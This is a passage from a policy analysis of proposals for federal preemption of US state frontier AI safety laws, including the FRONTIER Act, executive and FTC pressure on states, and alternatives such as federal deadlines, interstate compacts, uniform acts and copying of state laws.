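The next serious attempt came in June 2026 from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but not how people use them. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two software industry groups supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO and Public Citizen were among the organisations that questioned its preemption clause. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*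 (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors then split the draft into separate bills to suit the House committees. The catastrophic risk rules went into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced in the House on 23 July.

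The bill borrows heavily from the state laws. It uses the same 10^26 computing threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, and requires published frameworks, transparency reports, yearly audits and incident reports within 72 hours. But it defines a large developer as one that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending must also hire a federally licensed organisation to assess whether their safety measures are adequate. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation per day. A state attorney general who opts in could receive incident reports and sue under the federal Act, although a federal suit over the same violations would pause the state's suit.

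Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects:

- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, including how they test for and manage them;
- audits, verification and certification by outsiders;
- reports of safety incidents to government.

States would keep their general laws, their rules for people and companies that use AI, their protections for minors and control over their own purchases. The three subjects closed to the states cover most of what the California, New York and Illinois laws require, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists all three laws as targets.

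The statutory wording is less clear than the summary. "New" could mean obligations beyond the federal ones, or obligations that a state creates after the Act passes. On the second reading, SB 53 would survive because it is already in force. If someone sued, a court might settle the question by looking at what the sponsors intended.

Section 9 has no start date, so the bar would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. For up to twelve months, California could not enforce its framework rule and nobody could enforce a federal one. Section 9 has no end date either, so the bar would last until Congress repealed it.

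Some of the most demanding proposals seem to fall outside the clause. It does not mention whistleblower protections, limits on training a model, or orders to shut one down. California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections would therefore probably stand, and a state might lose the power to ask a developer for a safety report but keep the power to stop it from training the model. Developers would argue that Congress meant to preempt state rules on model development too, because one of the exceptions lets states regulate the use of AI only if they impose no obligations on development.

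On 19 November 2026 Trahan released an outline of a rewritten bill that would change section 9(b) to floor preemption, so stricter state laws would survive. The new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. She had not published the full text by 29 November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

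A federal floor would immediately set minimum rules in the 47 states without frontier laws, which accreditation could not do, but it would not necessarily reduce paperwork. The table extends the earlier count of one large developer's filings in 2028 and 2029, assuming the federal duties apply throughout and the company is below the higher federal tier.

| Arrangement | Filings over two years |
| --- | --- |
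| Three state laws, no federal Act | 29 |
| Ceiling preemption | 12 |
| Floor preemption, every state keeps its own filings | 41 |
| Floor preemption, and Illinois accepts federal compliance for its whole Act | 29 |

The 12 federal filings are eight risk summaries, two disclosure statements and two audit reports. If the federal law were only a floor, the developer would be no better off than today unless California and New York accepted federal filings. Their laws currently allow that only for incident reports.

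### What the November elections changed

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants a single standard for all 50 states. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, told a panel on 1 December that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA's economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure depends on his assumptions about growth. The estimate is also poor evidence about the cost of three frontier laws, because it covers state AI laws of every kind, and states enacted 131 of those in 2025 by CCIA's count.

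Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), told the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Courts could then resolve direct conflicts between federal and state law as they ordinarily do.

State legislators' positions are less clear. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who signed the letter against the freeze, said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. That division is close to the one in section 9. But he also plans to reintroduce his own frontier bill, and section 9(b) would bar Utah from imposing the bill's main duties.

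In November the Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. H.R. 9925 will expire with the old Congress on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first, and a successor will start in a House whose Democratic majority has little reason to accept a federal ceiling on state rules. A federal floor would still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. In June, Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preempting state AI laws would require a bipartisan compromise, and that is still true after the elections.

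Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. The states may well move first, since Democrats also took full control of six more state governments.

### Pressure without a statute

President Trump's order of 11 December 2025, Executive Order 14365, created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme, the money left over after a state has paid for building networks. The order told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their own grants, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

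An executive order gives instructions to federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler 2025) made this argument four days after the order, and governors of both parties agreed, including Ron DeSantis of Florida and Gavin Newsom of California. The task force can sue, but to block a state law it must convince a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. The broadband condition is open to a different objection, which is that Congress appropriated the money without it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported in June that the administration's effort had stalled in the courts.

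On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement announces how an agency interprets the law, and courts can disagree. Colorado had already replaced its Act in May. The FTC's theory would also be hard to apply to the frontier laws, which require developers to publish and report information but do not restrict what a model may output.

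Pressure on states can work without a court ruling. Colorado rewrote its law while suits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending, although its governor, Jared Polis, had wanted changes since he signed the original in 2024. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which used California's computing threshold and 15-day reporting deadline. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. But New York completed its amended Act and Illinois enacted SB 315 after the order, so the pressure seems to have worked mainly where state leaders were already sympathetic or doubtful. Pressure can discourage laws, but it doesn't give the states that legislate anyway a common text.

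### A federal deadline for the states

Congress can also set minimum requirements, give states a deadline to enact them, and have a federal agency administer them in any state that does not. It did this for mortgage lending in July 2008, during the housing collapse, with the SAFE Mortgage Licensing Act. The Act required loan originators, the people who arrange home loans, to pass a background check and a test and to complete 20 hours of training. States had one year to pass a conforming licensing law, or two if their legislature met every other year. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) could give a state making a good-faith effort up to two more years. If a state still had no adequate system, HUD would license its loan originators itself.

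State regulators' associations wrote a model law, and HUD reviewed it and found that it met the federal minimum, so a state that copied the text knew its law would meet that minimum too. Every state enacted a law, most of them in 2009 and 2010, and HUD does not appear to have had to take over licensing in any of them. By comparison, the ORSA Model Act took almost nine years to reach every state.

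Circumstances explain part of the difference. In 2009 few legislators wanted to defend mortgage brokers, and many states already licensed them. But the threat was also better designed than the NAIC's. The body making it clearly had the power to carry it out, and a state that refused would get the federal rules anyway, so it had nothing to gain by refusing. The 2019 reinsurance revisions had a similar federal backstop. The method is also on firm legal ground. In *New York v. United States* (1992) the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order a state to legislate, but may let it choose between regulating to federal standards and having federal law displace its own.

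This approach suits frontier AI less well because each state would have little to administer. Every state has mortgage brokers to license, but only a few have a frontier developer, and a developer's published framework is the same in every state. If Congress wrote the minimum duties and a federal agency could enforce them, 50 state versions of the same law would add little except more attorneys general able to sue, which the FRONTIER Act's opt-in already provides for.

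### Compacts, uniform acts and copying

An interstate compact would bind California, New York and Illinois more tightly than accreditation, and its joint agency could receive filings, license auditors and update the computing threshold. The Supreme Court has held that compacts need Congress's consent only if they increase state power and weaken federal power. A commission regulating the country's leading AI companies might need consent, and the current administration would have strong reason to argue that it does.

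An AI compact would likely form at about the pace of the insurance compact behind the Colorado ruling in *Amica v. Wertz*. That compact's commission could not set standards until 26 states, or states with 40 percent of the premiums, had joined. The compact met that threshold in 2006, about two years after the first states enacted it. California and New York, two of the three states that an AI compact would need from the start, stayed out for at least the insurance compact's first fifteen years.

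California now has less reason than before to bind its rules to an interstate compact. On 18 November Newsom released proposals under which the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The proposals would also let the state order a dangerous model shut down and cap recursive self-improvement. In a compact, California would need the other members' agreement for each of these changes.

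A uniform act leaves each state freer than accreditation does. The Uniform Law Commission usually reads a draft at two or more of its annual summer meetings, so a project begun in 2027 might produce a text in 2029 at the earliest, and each legislature would then decide whether to enact it. Adoption can be slow and uneven even when almost nobody has a reason to object, as with the commission's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which gives electronic signatures the same legal force as ink. Forty-nine states adopted it, but Illinois did so only in 2021, and New York kept its own statute. California, the first state to adopt it, changed the text.

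Copying another state's law has been the fastest route so far. It took New York a little over three months. Fiefia's bill in Utah shows that Republican legislators will borrow the same text. Each legislature is free to reject the text or add to it, as Illinois did with its audit requirement.

But nothing keeps the copied laws uniform afterwards. If California's legislature adopted Newsom's proposals, New York and Illinois would have to either follow or let their laws diverge from California's. The newly Democratic states would have to choose which version to copy. In practice, California would decide the content of the other states' laws, even though their voters have no say in who governs California. Their legislators could still refuse to follow.

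| Route | Speed | Uniformity | Room for stricter states | Democratic control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling preemption (section 9(b) as introduced) | Most duties about a year after enactment | High in three subjects | None in those subjects | Congress decides; state legislatures lose their say |
| Floor preemption (Trahan's outline) | The same | A national minimum, with differences above it | Yes | Congress and state legislatures both decide |
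| Executive Order 14365 and the FTC statement | Immediate, with uncertain effect | Low | Yes, at some risk | No legislature votes |
| Federal deadline, as in the SAFE Act | One to four years after enactment | A national minimum | Yes | State legislatures vote under threat |
| Interstate compact | Probably several years | High among members | Only if the compact allows it | Legislatures join, then a commission makes rules |
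| Uniform act | 2029 at the earliest, then state by state | Moderate | Yes | Each legislature votes freely |
| Copying | Months | High so far, but unstable | Yes | Each legislature votes freely |

### Who decides whether a state's law is protective enough

Floor preemption and accreditation both require someone to judge whether a state's law meets a common standard. The NAIC's reviewers check whether the law contains the significant elements of a model law. Under a floor, someone must decide whether a state's law is at least as protective as the federal Act, and Broadband Breakfast lists who would decide this as one of the questions that Trahan's outline raises.

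California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident is weaker than the federal 72 hours, so the federal deadline would apply. The definitions of a large developer are harder to compare. Suppose company A had revenue of $600 million last year and spent $300 million on AI development over three years, while company B had revenue of $150 million and spent $3 billion over the same periods. Both have trained a model above the computing threshold. California's law treats only A as large, and the FRONTIER Act treats only B as large. Neither definition is stricter, and the outcome also depends on whether the judge compares whole laws or single provisions.

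If Congress doesn't name a decision-maker, the courts decide by default. Under federal health privacy rules, for example, stricter state laws survive, and lawyers compare state and federal provisions one by one until a dispute reaches a judge. Judges are independent of both the states and the developers, but they act only when somebody sues, and two courts can disagree. Until the case ended, a company would have to comply with a state rule that might be invalid or risk a penalty.

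A federal agency could decide for the whole country whether a state's law meets a federal standard before the law takes effect. HUD did this for mortgage licensing, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration approves state workplace safety programmes that are at least as effective as its own. For AI, the obvious candidate is the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a position the FRONTIER Act would create. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official. But the current administration has a task force for suing states over their AI laws, and it called Utah's bill "unfixable". An Under Secretary in this administration might find few state laws protective enough, while one serving under a different president might approve nearly all of them.

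Congress has also let state regulators decide whether states have met its conditions. In 1999 it threatened to create a national licensing body for insurance agents unless a majority of states passed uniform or reciprocal licensing laws within three years. It let the NAIC determine whether they had, subject to review in federal court, and in 2002 the NAIC found that enough states had complied. The commissioners knew the subject better than any court, but they also had a strong interest in finding compliance, since otherwise the national body would have been created. A similar arrangement for frontier AI would rely on three state agencies that have barely started work, and California would be judged by the two states that copied its law.

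A simpler solution is to leave the judge less to decide. When Congress passed its own electronic signatures law in 2000, it let a state displace the main federal rule by enacting the uniform act in the form the commission had approved, so the main question was whether two texts matched. An AI statute could do something similar with the NAIC's method, listing the elements that count, such as the reporting deadline, the audit and the definition of a covered developer, and setting a minimum for each. The Under Secretary could then find in writing that a state law fell short on a listed element, a court could review the finding, and the state law would stay in force until then. The developer definition would still need its own rule, perhaps that a state must cover every company the federal Act covers and may cover more.
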